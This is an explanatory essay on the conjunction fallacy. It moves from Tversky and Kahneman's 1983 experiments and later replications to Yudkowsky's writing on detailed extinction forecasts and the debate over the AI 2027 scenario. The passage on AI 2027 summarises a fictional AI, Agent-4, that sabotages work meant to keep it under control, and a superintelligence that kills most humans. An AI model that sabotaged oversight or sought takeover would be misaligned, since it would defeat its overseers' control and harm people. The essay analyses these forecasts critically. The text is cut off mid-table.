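# The conjunction fallacy and detailed stories of AI extinction

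## The 1983 experiments on added detail and judged probability

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things more probable together than one of them is alone. For example, someone commits it by thinking that a deadly flood caused by an earthquake is more likely than a deadly flood from any cause. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gathered the classic evidence for the fallacy by testing more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems. Most of the problems were about people, illnesses or sport, but a few were about forecasts. Forecasts of disaster are often scenarios, which describe one particular sequence of future events. Adding a fitting detail can make a scenario easier to believe, even though it can only lower the scenario's probability. In 2007 and 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of artificial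 intelligence, applied the forecasting results to predictions of catastrophe. Critics and defenders of detailed AI takeover stories now both draw on those results.

The fallacy breaks the conjunction rule, a law of probability under which "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone or B alone. For example, if 5 women in a group of 100 are bank tellers, at most 5 can be feminist bank tellers. In symbols, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), where P(B given A) is a conditional probability, the probability of B assuming that A has happened. Since P(B given A) cannot exceed 1, the product cannot exceed P(A). The rule holds whether or not A and B influence each other. It also holds when nobody knows the true probabilities, so psychologists can use it to check judgments about events that happen only once.

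### Linda and representativeness

Tversky and Kahneman traced the error to representativeness, meaning how well an outcome fits one's picture of the person or process that would produce it. People asked for a probability often judge this fit instead. This usually does little harm because typical things tend to be common, but a narrow category can be typical and still contain few people. Of 105 Stanford students, 68% thought it more representative of a female Stanford student to weigh between 124 and 125 pounds than to weigh more than 135. In a different group, 78% correctly said that more of these women weighed over 135 pounds.

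The best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply as a student about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option. It fits her description better, but it cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. When the experimenters left out the description and called Linda only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone answered correctly, which is good evidence that the fit between the description and the added detail produced the error.

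To discourage the error, the experimenters reworded the plain statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was also a feminist, but 57% of a new group still rated it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller. When offered a hypothetical $10 bet on one of the two statements, 56% chose the feminist bank teller, which could not be the better bet. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better, though 36% of them erred on a version with rating scales. Knowledge of the subject gave little protection. Practising physicians ranked a rare symptom combined with a common one as more likely than the rare symptom alone in 91% of cases on average.

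### The forecasting experiments

In April 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 undergraduates to estimate the probability of several events in 1983, on a nine-step scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. Half of them judged a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half judged an earthquake in California that would cause a flood drowning more than 1,000. The plain flood got 2.2% and the earthquake with its flood 3.1%. (These are geometric means, averages that a few very high answers distort less than they would an ordinary average.)

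Three months later, Tversky and Kahneman repeated the exercise with 115 participants at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts in industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The geometric mean of their estimates was 0.14%. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year, and their geometric mean was 0.47%. The two events together cannot be more probable than the suspension alone, because the suspension occurs whenever both do.

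Tversky and Kahneman proposed that a plausible cause has this effect because it leads people to answer an easier question. People more naturally ask whether relations would collapse if Soviet troops entered Poland than how probable it is that the troops will go in and relations will then collapse. The answer to the easier question is a high conditional probability, which acts as an anchor and raises their estimate that both events will happen.

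Two versions of a problem about a health survey isolate the effect of a causal link. In the first, 58% of students thought it more probable that Mr. F., a man drawn at random from the survey, had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. In the second, the experimenters gave the age to an unrelated man, Mr. G., and errors fell to 29%. This change cut the connection between age and illness but left the probability of each separate fact the same. In another version of the survey problem, students estimated percentages. Those who committed the fallacy estimated on average that 45% of the men were both over 55 and had had a heart attack, while a separate group, asked for the rate of heart attacks among men over 55, answered 59%. So people's answers to the first question drift towards the answer to the second, but people do not simply mistake one question for the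 other.

Adding a motive, like adding a cause, can make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described John P., a mild-mannered importer with an old conviction for smuggling, now under police investigation, and had students rank four possible findings. One group's list said that he had killed one of his employees. The other group's list said that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". The second statement covers fewer cases, since he might have killed for revenge or in self-defence. But 50% of the second group ranked the killing above the possibility that Mr. P. was a drug addict, compared with only 23% of the first. The experimenters concluded from this and similar problems that a motive or cause raises the estimate when it explains the event well, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not have come to mind unprompted. The last condition may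 explain a weaker result from Istanbul, because anyone who imagines a large fall in oil consumption probably thinks of prices anyway. Forecasters there gave a probability of 0.22% to a 30% fall in American oil consumption and 0.36% to the same fall with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

### Two groups, and the size of the error

Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so the inconsistency was between the averages of two groups, not within any one person's answers. The students who chose between two statements about Linda saw both and could have noticed that one contained the other. Tversky and Kahneman used "conjunction fallacy" only for errors in such direct comparisons and called a difference between groups a "conjunction error". Statistical training helped people only when the direct comparison was transparent.

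A reader of a published story is in the same position as the forecasters, seeing only one detailed version, without a bare statement of its ending for comparison. Tversky and Kahneman thought tests between groups were the more realistic guide to everyday reasoning because a physician, judge or political analyst concentrates on one event and rarely has reason to look for a broader one that should be at least as probable.

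A break in relations must be at least as probable as an invasion of Poland with a break, so the forecasters' estimates of 0.14% and 0.47% have to move towards each other by a combined factor of at least 0.47/0.14, or about 3.4. This minimum correction is too small because it makes the two probabilities equal, as though relations could break down only after an invasion. They might also have broken down over Berlin, a shot-down aircraft or a spy scandal. If half of all possible breaks would come about without an invasion, a break is twice as probable as an invasion with a break, and the correction doubles to 6.7. In general, the correction is 3.4 divided by the share of breaks that would involve an invasion.

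| Forecast for 1983 | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause | Smallest correction | Correction if half the cases had another cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood drowning over 1,000 (students) | 2.2% | 3.1% | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Break in US-Soviet relations (forecasters) | 0.14% | 0.47% | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption (forecasters) | 0.22% | 0.36% | 1.6 | 3.3 |

The arithmetic doesn't show which estimate should change. The group that read about Poland may have guessed too high, or the group that did not may have guessed too low because they didn't think of anything that could cause a break in relations. In the second case, the scenario helped its readers by describing a possible cause. Tversky and Kahneman allowed that people might overestimate the probability of representative events, underestimate that of less representative ones, or do both. The outcome in 1983 doesn't show which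 estimate was better, because no invasion and no break in relations was the likely result at either 0.14% or 0.47%.

The experiments also don't show how common such errors are in ordinary life. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce the errors, and warned against using the results to estimate their frequency. They did think the underlying tendency was more common than violations of the conjunction rule, because a person can greatly overestimate the probability of a good story without breaking the rule.

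Tversky and Kahneman had a mixed view of scenarios. They thought scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set bounds on its probability, but can be badly misleading as the main instrument for measuring probability. Added causally linked detail is one reason. Another is that scenarios make an outcome that a chain of likely steps would produce, such as the success of a plan, seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. Failure is a disjunctive event, meaning that it can happen in any of several ways, so it is at least as probable as the most likely of them. But it seems remote because no single story of how the plan goes wrong sounds convincing. Tversky and Kahneman compared the analyst who enriches a scenario to a lawyer who fills gaps in the evidence with guesses about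 motive, which make the case more coherent but less probable.

They also recognized that people can have a good reason to prefer detail. A forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% is more useful than one that puts it between 3% and 12%, though the wider range is more likely to be right. A speaker who wants to be informative will therefore accept some risk of error. Tversky and Kahneman doubted that this explained their results, because people made the same errors in numerical estimates and in choosing bets, where being informative has no benefit.

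### The dispute over wording and counting

The most sustained criticism concerns the word "probable". Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argued that people in the Linda experiment answer a sensible question, but not the one the experimenters intended. In ordinary speech "probable" can mean plausible, credible or supported by the evidence. Listeners also assume that a speaker tells them things for a reason. The description of Linda would be pointless if the question were purely mathematical, so people choose a meaning of "probable" that makes the description relevant.

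To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave 18 students in Munich the Linda problem and then had them explain "probability" to an imaginary person who did not know the German word. Fifteen of the 18 broke the conjunction rule. Only 7 of the students' 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and "possibility" was the most frequent. In a further experiment, the researchers first asked how good an example Linda was of each category, so that her description was relevant to a question before the one about probability. Violations fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who reasoned aloud.

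Asking for numbers of people made a greater difference. When students estimated how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were feminist bank tellers, none of 20 broke the rule in one experiment and 3 of 23 did in another. Tversky and Kahneman had already found something similar with their health survey. When they asked for percentages, 65% of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% did. Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting individuals makes people see that one group is part of the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer attributed the difference to the wording instead. They found that 67% of answers still broke the rule when the question described 200 women, said Linda was chosen from them at random, and asked for a "probability".

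Hertwig and Gigerenzer's evidence makes it hard to treat 85% as a measure of irrationality, but it casts less doubt on the forecasting results. The students whose error rate was 65% on the health survey were estimating percentages, and their question didn't use the word "probability". Professional forecasters choosing a figure between 0.01% and 50% are also unlikely to have thought they were being asked what was conceivable. And every participant in Hertwig and Gigerenzer's experiments judged both the single category and the combined one, the arrangement most likely to expose the inconsistency, so a separate test was needed to show whether counting also protects people who see only one version.

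Hertwig and Kahneman ran that test together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and reported it in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). They gave separate groups one description each and asked how many of 100 people like Linda would fit it. Hertwig suspected that people might read "bank tellers and feminists" as both groups added together, as they would read "friends and colleagues" in a party invitation, so they also tried "bank tellers and are feminists", which rules that reading out. Kahneman predicted that people would still make the error with the new wording.

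In the first experiment, with about 108 students per group, each person also judged an unrelated category, high school teachers. The average estimate was 24.6 for bank tellers but 39.9 for "bank tellers and feminists" and 40.2 for "and are feminists", as Kahneman had predicted. Hertwig then proposed dropping the unrelated category. Without it, the averages were 21.4 for bank tellers, 30.4 for the "and" phrase and 21.8 for the "and are" phrase, so the effect disappeared when the wording was clear. Kahneman responded by adding five unrelated categories and having people rank them all first. The effect returned, with averages of 14.3 for bank tellers, 26.4 for the "and" phrase and 22.8 for the "and are" phrase.

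Neither Kahneman nor Hertwig had predicted this pattern, and they interpreted it differently. Kahneman inferred that comparing categories encourages people to think in terms of typical cases, and that people read a phrase more carefully when it appears alone. Hertwig pointed out that the extra categories had lowered the estimate for bank tellers but barely changed the one for the clearly worded combination. In this case at least, the gap seems to have appeared because the bank teller estimate fell.

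### Replications and rival explanations

Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the 2001 design with 1,032 people recruited online, after registering their predictions. They left out the unrelated categories, as in the conditions where Hertwig's wording had removed the effect, but this time the effect remained. Out of 100 women like Linda, people expected 9.9 bank tellers, 18.8 "bank tellers and feminists" and 19.6 "bank tellers and are feminists". The groups were more than twice as large as those of 2001, so this result deserves more weight on whether the ambiguity of "and" explains the effect.

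The error depends heavily on the materials. The same people showed no effect when they judged James, a college dropout from a bohemian family. They estimated 18.4 Republicans, against 15.2 and 15.6 for the two phrases describing him as both a Republican and an artist. The joint study had also found inconsistent results for James. Chandrashekar and colleagues noted that people thought James a weaker example of an artist (36 in 100) than Linda was of a feminist (58 in 100), so the added detail did less to make the description fit him.

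Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the newest large test, a survey of 2,058 American adults reported in *Twin-2K-500*. One group rated on a six-point scale how probable it was that Linda was a bank teller, and another rated how probable it was that she was a feminist bank teller. The feminist bank teller again got the higher average rating, and the result held when the same people answered again a few weeks later. The Linda effect between groups is therefore about as secure as findings in this field get. But both large replications used personality sketches, so they support the result for the Istanbul forecasts only by analogy.

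Payment and reflection can reduce the error but don't eliminate it. Yechiam and Zeif (2023), in *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments*, pooled experiments with 3,276 participants and found that 55% of answers were correct among people paid for being right, compared with 45% among the rest. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, compared Linda-like problems with a game of chance in which the odds were shown. A single player had to draw a blue chip from a bag, while a rival team won only if both its members drew blue, and one of them had the same odds as the single player. Some adults still backed the team, and those who did so more often also tended to make more errors on the Linda-like problems. Thinking aloud reduced errors on those problems but not in the game, which suggests that more than one mental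 process is involved.

Psychologists still disagree about what those processes are. Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, collected results that are hard to explain by representativeness. For example, people often commit the fallacy when judging the eyes and hair of aliens on imaginary planets, though nobody has a picture of a typical one. Across experiments, the error rate runs from about 10%, when both parts of the conjunction seem improbable, to 85%, when an improbable part joins a probable one. Costello and Watts proposed that people reason by the laws of probability but with random noise. In their original model, noise could not push the error rate above 50% or raise the average estimate for a conjunction above that for its less probable part, so they had to extend the model to account for the error rates in the Linda problem.

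Costello and Watts also cite experiments in which people often bet on a conjunction of future events over one of its parts. They argue that these results count against representativeness too, because a future event is not a member of a category. But Tversky and Kahneman defined representativeness more broadly, so that an outcome could represent not only a person but also a world economy, if the economy had a propensity to produce it. A diplomatic crisis after an invasion of Poland fits that definition.

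## Yudkowsky's two texts on detail and extinction risk

Knowing about the Linda problem does little to help someone who reads a single detailed forecast with no simpler version to compare it with. In the short blog post *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky (2007) asked what such a reader should do. He had already drafted a longer piece for people who assess global catastrophes, published as a book chapter in 2008. In it, he applied the same research to spending on defences, reassuring forecasts and human extinction.

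### The word "and"

People who have heard of the conjunction fallacy can get a test problem right by noticing that one option contains the other. Yudkowsky called this a band-aid, because it would not have helped the forecasters who saw only the statement about Poland. He asked how they could have avoided the error without knowing that anyone was testing them for it.

Yudkowsky's main answer was that the word "and" should have alarmed the forecasters. A forecaster asked about an invasion and a diplomatic break should notice that both must happen, and should divide the estimate by at least four. Dividing by four is slightly more than the minimum correction of 3.4, and would be right if about five in six breaks in relations involved an invasion.

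He also suggested that the forecasters could have thought of other reasons for a break, because the plain statement covers a break for any reason. This would have raised the low estimate instead of lowering the high one. Yudkowsky gave the idea one short paragraph and spent the rest of the post on penalizing detail. But either group's estimate may have been the less accurate one, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one remedy to the other.

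To show how large the penalty should be, Yudkowsky used a 1981 experiment in which 68% of people thought President Reagan more likely to support unwed mothers and cut federal support to local governments than to support unwed mothers. They seemed to average the two claims, so that the plausible cut made up for the implausible support. Yudkowsky recommended adding the improbabilities instead, measured in bits. An event with probability P has an improbability of −log₂ P bits, so each additional bit halves the probability. If the cut has a probability of 1 in 2 (1 bit) and support for unwed mothers has a probability of 1 in 16 (4 bits), together they come to 5 bits, or 1 in 32. Averaging gives 2.5 bits, or about 1 in 6, which makes the pair look nearly three times as likely as the support alone.

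Adding 1 and 4 assumes that the two decisions are unrelated. If they are connected, the figure for the cut has to be calculated from its conditional probability given the support. For example, Reagan might support unwed mothers only as part of a bargain that included the cut. If the conditional probability is 90%, the cut adds 0.15 bits, and the pair has a probability of about 1 in 18. The total can never fall below 4 bits, but a detail that follows closely from the rest of a story makes it only slightly less probable. In a companion post, *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky asked readers how many details their favourite futurists add to their predictions. The number of details is a poor guide to how improbable a prediction is unless the reader also considers how they are connected.

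People can't always calculate probabilities, so Yudkowsky wanted them to develop a feeling for how much added detail lowers them. His example was a bet that Tversky and Kahneman had offered 125 students. Each student chose a sequence and would win $25 if it came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Most (65%) chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence contains the shorter one. The longer sequence has a larger share of green, so it looks more typical of a mostly green die. But its chance of starting at any given roll is about 0.5%, compared with 0.8% for the shorter one. Yudkowsky thought the students should have been drawn to the shorter sequence simply because it was short.

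### "How do we know this detail?"

One well-supported claim can make the claims packaged with it seem more credible. Yudkowsky recalled a conversation with an admirer of a futurist who held that universes replicate through black holes, and that universes have evolved to make advanced civilizations manufacture those black holes. Evidence that universes replicate would support only the first of these claims, but the admirer had accepted them all as one story. Yudkowsky recommended separating the details and asking of each one, "How do we know this detail?"

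He applied the question to a story about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the scale of molecules. In the story, China refuses to abide by an international agreement to control the technology, an arms race follows, and humanity descends into nanotechnological war. Yudkowsky asked how the storyteller knows the country will be China. There may be good reasons to expect some country to refuse, but they don't identify the country. Suppose, for illustration, that the country would be China in one case out of three. Naming China then divides the story's probability by three, which adds about 1.6 bits. A war that began with another country's refusal would be just as dangerous, so the storyteller can leave China out and give the same warning with a better chance of being right.

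The arms race is harder to leave out because it explains how a broken agreement leads to war. It needs its own evidence, which a storyteller may be able to supply. So a reader can use Yudkowsky's question to separate the details that someone has reason to believe from those that only make the story more vivid, without ruling out detailed scenarios.

### Insurance and narrow defences

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008), the book chapter, covers about ten kinds of error and gives one section to the conjunction fallacy. That section has the same figures and argument as his August 2006 draft, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, so the reasoning is a year older than the blog post. Yudkowsky made small wording changes before publication, such as replacing "a story" with "a hypothesis" in a sentence about adding detail.

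In both versions, Yudkowsky wrote that the conjunction fallacy had survived every experimental test meant to disprove it. That claim was too strong, because Hertwig and Kahneman's joint study of 2001 had already found a condition in which clearer wording removed the Linda effect. His own example, the bet on the die, is better evidence that misunderstanding can't explain every case, because the students were playing for real money and only had to choose the sequence most likely to win it.

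Yudkowsky cites *Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions* (Johnson, Hershey and colleagues, 1993) as evidence about how people pay for protection. The researchers asked business students who were due to travel to Bangkok what they would pay for insurance against terrorism. According to Yudkowsky, one group would pay an average of $17.19 to cover the flight home, a second group $13.90 to cover the flights in both directions, and a third group $7.44 to cover the complete trip. The complete trip includes both flights, so covering it should have been worth the most, but the students would pay 2.3 times as much to cover only the flight home.

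The purchases were hypothetical, though Johnson and colleagues thought examples from insurance markets pointed to the same effects in real purchases. People may also pay extra because the thought of a bomb on an aircraft is especially frightening, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference in price came from misjudged probabilities.

Another result from the same research suggests that the broad policy may have seemed worth too little. Craig Fox recounts in *The Impact of Extreme Events in Decisions Under Uncertainty* that people would pay more for hospital insurance that covered "any disease or accident" than for one that covered a stay "for any reason". Unpacking means naming particular ways a general event could happen, and Fox proposed that it helps people remember past cases. If so, those who priced the broader hospital policy may have failed to think of everything it covered.

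Yudkowsky suggested that people might pay more for diplomacy to prevent a nanotechnological war by China than for an engineering project to defend against a nanotechnological attack from any source. The general threat is less vivid, but a defence against it would work in more cases. He thought it would be even better to make humanity harder to wipe out, whatever the threat, for instance by colonizing space. He also cited the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had complained that the US government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" of terrorism and taking resources away from emergency services that could respond to any disaster.

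After the attacks of September 2001, Fox similarly worried that the public might demand that officials reduce the risk of hijacking almost to zero while neglecting mechanical failure, collisions, sabotage and missiles.

The insurance study makes this kind of misallocation plausible, but it measured what individual travellers would pay, not how governments divide a budget. A broad defence is also better than a narrow one only if it works well enough. Suppose China would be responsible for a third of all nanotechnological attacks, diplomacy would prevent 60% of those, and the engineering project would stop 10% of attacks from anywhere. Diplomacy would then prevent 20% of all attacks, twice as many as the project.

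### Reassurance and disjunctive risks

Yudkowsky applied the same criticism to people who say there is nothing to fear. Someone may argue that a technology is safe because of A, B, C, D and E, when the failure of any one of the five could kill everyone. In his made-up example, a United Nations commission develops nanotechnology first and prevents its spread until a defensive shield exists, the shield stops every accidental or malicious outbreak, and all of this lasts indefinitely. The detail makes the plan sound thorough, but each part is one more thing that has to go right. If a plan has five independent parts, each 90% likely to hold, the chance that they all hold is about 59%.

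The calculation would be very different if the five reasons were backups, any one of which was enough to prevent disaster. Five independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail only once in 100,000 cases. Anyone judging a long reassurance therefore has to find out whether it requires every item to hold, as the commission and its shield do, or only one.

Yudkowsky also reported Tversky and Kahneman's more general finding that people tend to overestimate the chance that many likely events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely events will. He gave the example of seven events. If the events are independent and each has a probability of 90%, the chance that all of them happen is 0.9⁷, or 48%. If each instead has a probability of 10%, the chance that none happens is also 0.9⁷, so the chance of at least one is 52%.

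Bar-Hillel, a psychologist, had offered people bets with these odds, using bags of coloured marbles. Most people preferred a 48% chance of drawing a red marble seven times in a row to an even bet on a single draw. They also preferred the even bet to a 52% chance of drawing at least one red marble in seven tries. A likely explanation is that people start from the probability of drawing red on a single try, which was 90% in the first case and 10% in the second, and don't adjust it enough. Since the true odds were only two percentage points from even in each case, the choices show the direction of the error but not that it is large.

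Yudkowsky then pointed out that human extinction in the next century is a disjunctive event, meaning that it could result from any of the dangers described in the book or from something none of its contributors had foreseen. He added that "disjunctions make for an awkward and unpoetic-sounding prophecy". One way for the world to end makes a better story than a list of a dozen, but the list is more likely to include the correct one. A reader who finds every story of extinction far-fetched may therefore still be underestimating the probability of extinction.

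How much this matters depends on the probabilities of the separate dangers. Seven independent dangers with a probability of 10% each give a 52% chance of at least one, but seven at 1 in 10,000 each give about 0.07%. The dangers may also be connected, since hostility between governments could make both a nuclear war and an engineered plague more likely. Depending on how much they overlap, the chance of at least one of seven 10% dangers can be anywhere from 10% to 70%. Yudkowsky gave no probability for extinction in either text. His argument supports doubting any particular story of how extinction will happen, without dismissing the general possibility when that story fails.

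Each route to extinction is also a conjunction. A plague could end humanity only if someone created the germ, it got out, and it reached and killed people everywhere. Listing the routes to an event can make it look likely, while listing the steps along one route can make the same event look unlikely. Yudkowsky later criticized the "multiple-stage fallacy", his name for making an event look improbable by splitting it into many stages and multiplying probabilities that are too low.

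### Advice for critics and storytellers

Elsewhere in the chapter, Yudkowsky feared that stories influence people's estimates even when people know the stories are invented. He noticed that news reports on artificial intelligence often mentioned the *Terminator* films, as though the events in them had happened once and might happen again. Storytellers need concrete detail to make a scene convincing, he wrote, "but in forecasting, every added detail is an extra burden".

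He also warned against using psychology to win arguments. Anyone who knows enough biases can find one to match any unwelcome idea, so he advised critics to begin with factual errors. But he thought research on biases was harder to abuse than psychoanalysis. Someone who accuses a forecaster of the conjunction fallacy, for example, naturally goes on to list the details that make the forecast improbable, and others can then dispute each one.

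Yudkowsky said he had made the same mistake. He had once put a 90% probability on artificial intelligence arriving between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 as the most likely year. By the time he wrote the chapter, he thought the forecast seemed "like complete gibberish", and he could no longer say where he had got the numbers.

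## AI 2027 and the dispute over multiplying the steps

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), published in April, is the most widely read detailed forecast of an AI takeover. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI overtakes humanity by the end of 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills almost everyone in 2030. The story is far more detailed than the story of nanotechnological war that Yudkowsky had criticized, and a critic soon compared it to the Linda problem. Defenders of such forecasts reply that multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps can make almost any event look impossible.

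### The scenario and what its authors claim for it

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at the AI company OpenAI. He wrote the scenario with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI agents to speed up its own research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI. In mid-2026 China starts to merge its AI research into one national effort, and early in 2027 steals an OpenBrain model. By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The company's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging the work meant to keep it under control, and someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of executives and officials must then decide whether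 to keep using Agent-4.

In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps developing its AI and has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, by December 2027. The AI builds up a robot economy and then kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design and humans keep control.

*AI 2027* aimed for "predictive accuracy", but its authors also wrote that it depicted one of many possible futures. They thought a concrete story would reveal connections that vague claims hide, let critics say exactly where they disagreed, and let everyone check later who was right. In a 2026 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland added that a story feels more real to a wide audience than an abstract argument. That is a good reason to write a story, but it is also why Tversky and Kahneman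 distrusted scenarios as a way to measure probability.

Lifland said the second ending was partly there to keep readers from thinking the authors were surer of disaster than they were. They had tried to write a happier ending that didn't depend on solving the problem in two or three months, but nothing they wrote seemed realistic. The published slowdown ending is also a conjunction, and a sympathetic reviewer thought that even it relied on "wildly optimistic miracles" (*Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, where Yudkowsky works).

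*AI 2027* never presented its whole story as likely. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI to take off, but their median estimates were later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly. Lifland put the probability of the particular goals they gave the AI at perhaps 10% or 20%.

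He also explained why a forecaster can't simply choose the likeliest event for each month. If each month has a 3% chance of an extraordinary event, the best guess for any one month is that none will happen, but the chance of at least one over two years is 52%. A realistic story therefore needs some surprises, even though each one makes the story less probable.

### Marcus's calculation

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, approved of trying to shake people into action but thought AI 2027 was fiction. It reminded him of the Linda problem, because people love vivid scenarios and are bad at judging how probable they are. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he called the story "a house of improbable longshots". One longshot was that AI agents would be great at helping with AI research by the end of 2025. Others included new forms of machine memory, specific political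 decisions, specific motives in the machines, and humans giving up without a fight.

He then supposed that the story needed eight such conditions, that each had a 5% chance, and that they were independent. The probability of all eight happening would be 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. He considered 5% generous. He concluded that the chance that domesticated human-like animals would replace us all within a decade was "indistinguishable from zero".

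Marcus was right that this exact story is very improbable. He could have used higher figures, since eight independent conditions with a 50% chance each would all hold only once in 256 cases. A reader absorbed in the plot can easily forget this, and the dates and graphs in AI 2027 may make it easier to forget.

But his conclusion is about a broader event than his calculation, which covers only a future in which all eight conditions come true on schedule. AI could replace humanity without a Chinese theft, without car factories being converted to make robots, or in 2034 instead of 2030. Because AI could replace humanity in more than one way, the probability of one of them is only a lower limit on the probability that it happens at all.

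Marcus wrote that if one advance arrived late, everything after it would move back, perhaps by years or decades. His multiplication, however, counts a late advance as a failure that ends the story. Elsewhere in the essay, he said more cautiously that he couldn't promise that human-level AI wouldn't arrive within ten years, and that the world wasn't prepared for it. Anyone who quotes 4 in 100 billion as the chance that AI will displace humanity therefore claims more than Marcus's reasoning supports.

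### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky had criticized this kind of calculation in 2016. He first called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", because people who use it often say they are avoiding the conjunction fallacy. He later renamed it the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1 in 64, and Silver put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 2%.

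By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

Yudkowsky identified three common mistakes in such estimates. One is to multiply unconditional probabilities. The probability for a late stage should be conditional on Trump having passed every earlier one, because a candidate who has survived the early primaries is stronger than he looked the previous summer. Even forecasters who know this may adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing one.

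Another mistake is to include stages that the outcome doesn't require. Yudkowsky didn't think this had mattered much in Silver's case, but Arbital's later *Multiple stage fallacy* pointed out that Trump collected enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that was supposed to be the sixth.

People are also reluctant to give high probabilities. To match the markets' 74%, a forecaster would have needed about 90% for one remaining stage and 80% for the other. Those numbers seem overconfident, especially to someone who has read about overconfidence. But a forecaster who never goes above 50% will put any event with ten stages below 1 in 1,000, and a motivated sceptic can always lower the estimate further by adding another stage.

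The Trump example is weaker evidence than it first appears. If Silver had kept 50% for each of the first four stages and used the markets' 74% for the last two together, his estimate would have risen only from 1.6% to 4.6%. Yudkowsky accepted that a low estimate in 2015 might have been reasonable. And one surprising victory can't show that estimates made in stages are usually too low.

The criticism applies more strongly to Marcus's calculation, because he assumed independence "for simplicity". An AI that greatly speeds up research makes the next advance more likely and gives rival governments a stronger reason to steal that AI. Suppose the first condition still has a probability of 5%, but each of the other seven has a probability of 50% given those before it. The product is 0.05 × 0.5⁷, or about 4 in 10,000, which is ten million times larger than Marcus's figure. The whole story would still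 be improbable, but no longer nearly impossible. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

### Kaufman's defence of breaking estimates down

Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps is valid if each one is conditional on the steps before it. Yudkowsky nonetheless advised people never to reason this way, and called one blogger's estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example.

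The blogger was Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. He had also looked for other routes to revival and found none that was nearly as likely. He wanted cryonics to work, and had decided before doing the calculation what probability would persuade him to sign up, so he was not a motivated sceptic.

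Kaufman conceded that it is hard to imagine having been surprised several times in a row, and that this is a reason to trust such estimates less. In his first attempt, the categories for "other" problems alone added up to a 75% chance of failure. But he thought that breaking a question into steps usually helps. He said businesses estimate how many people who see an offer will go on to buy much better this way than by guessing the overall rate. However, businesses can often check each step against records of past customers, while there are no past AI takeovers to provide such records.

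### Bentham's Bulldog and conditional estimates

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog used stages to dispute this in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, listing five developments that could each prevent extinction. Several involve alignment, which means making an AI's goals match what people want.

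| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does, if nothing above it has | Chance of catastrophe remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training aligns them | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods | 70% | 8.1% |
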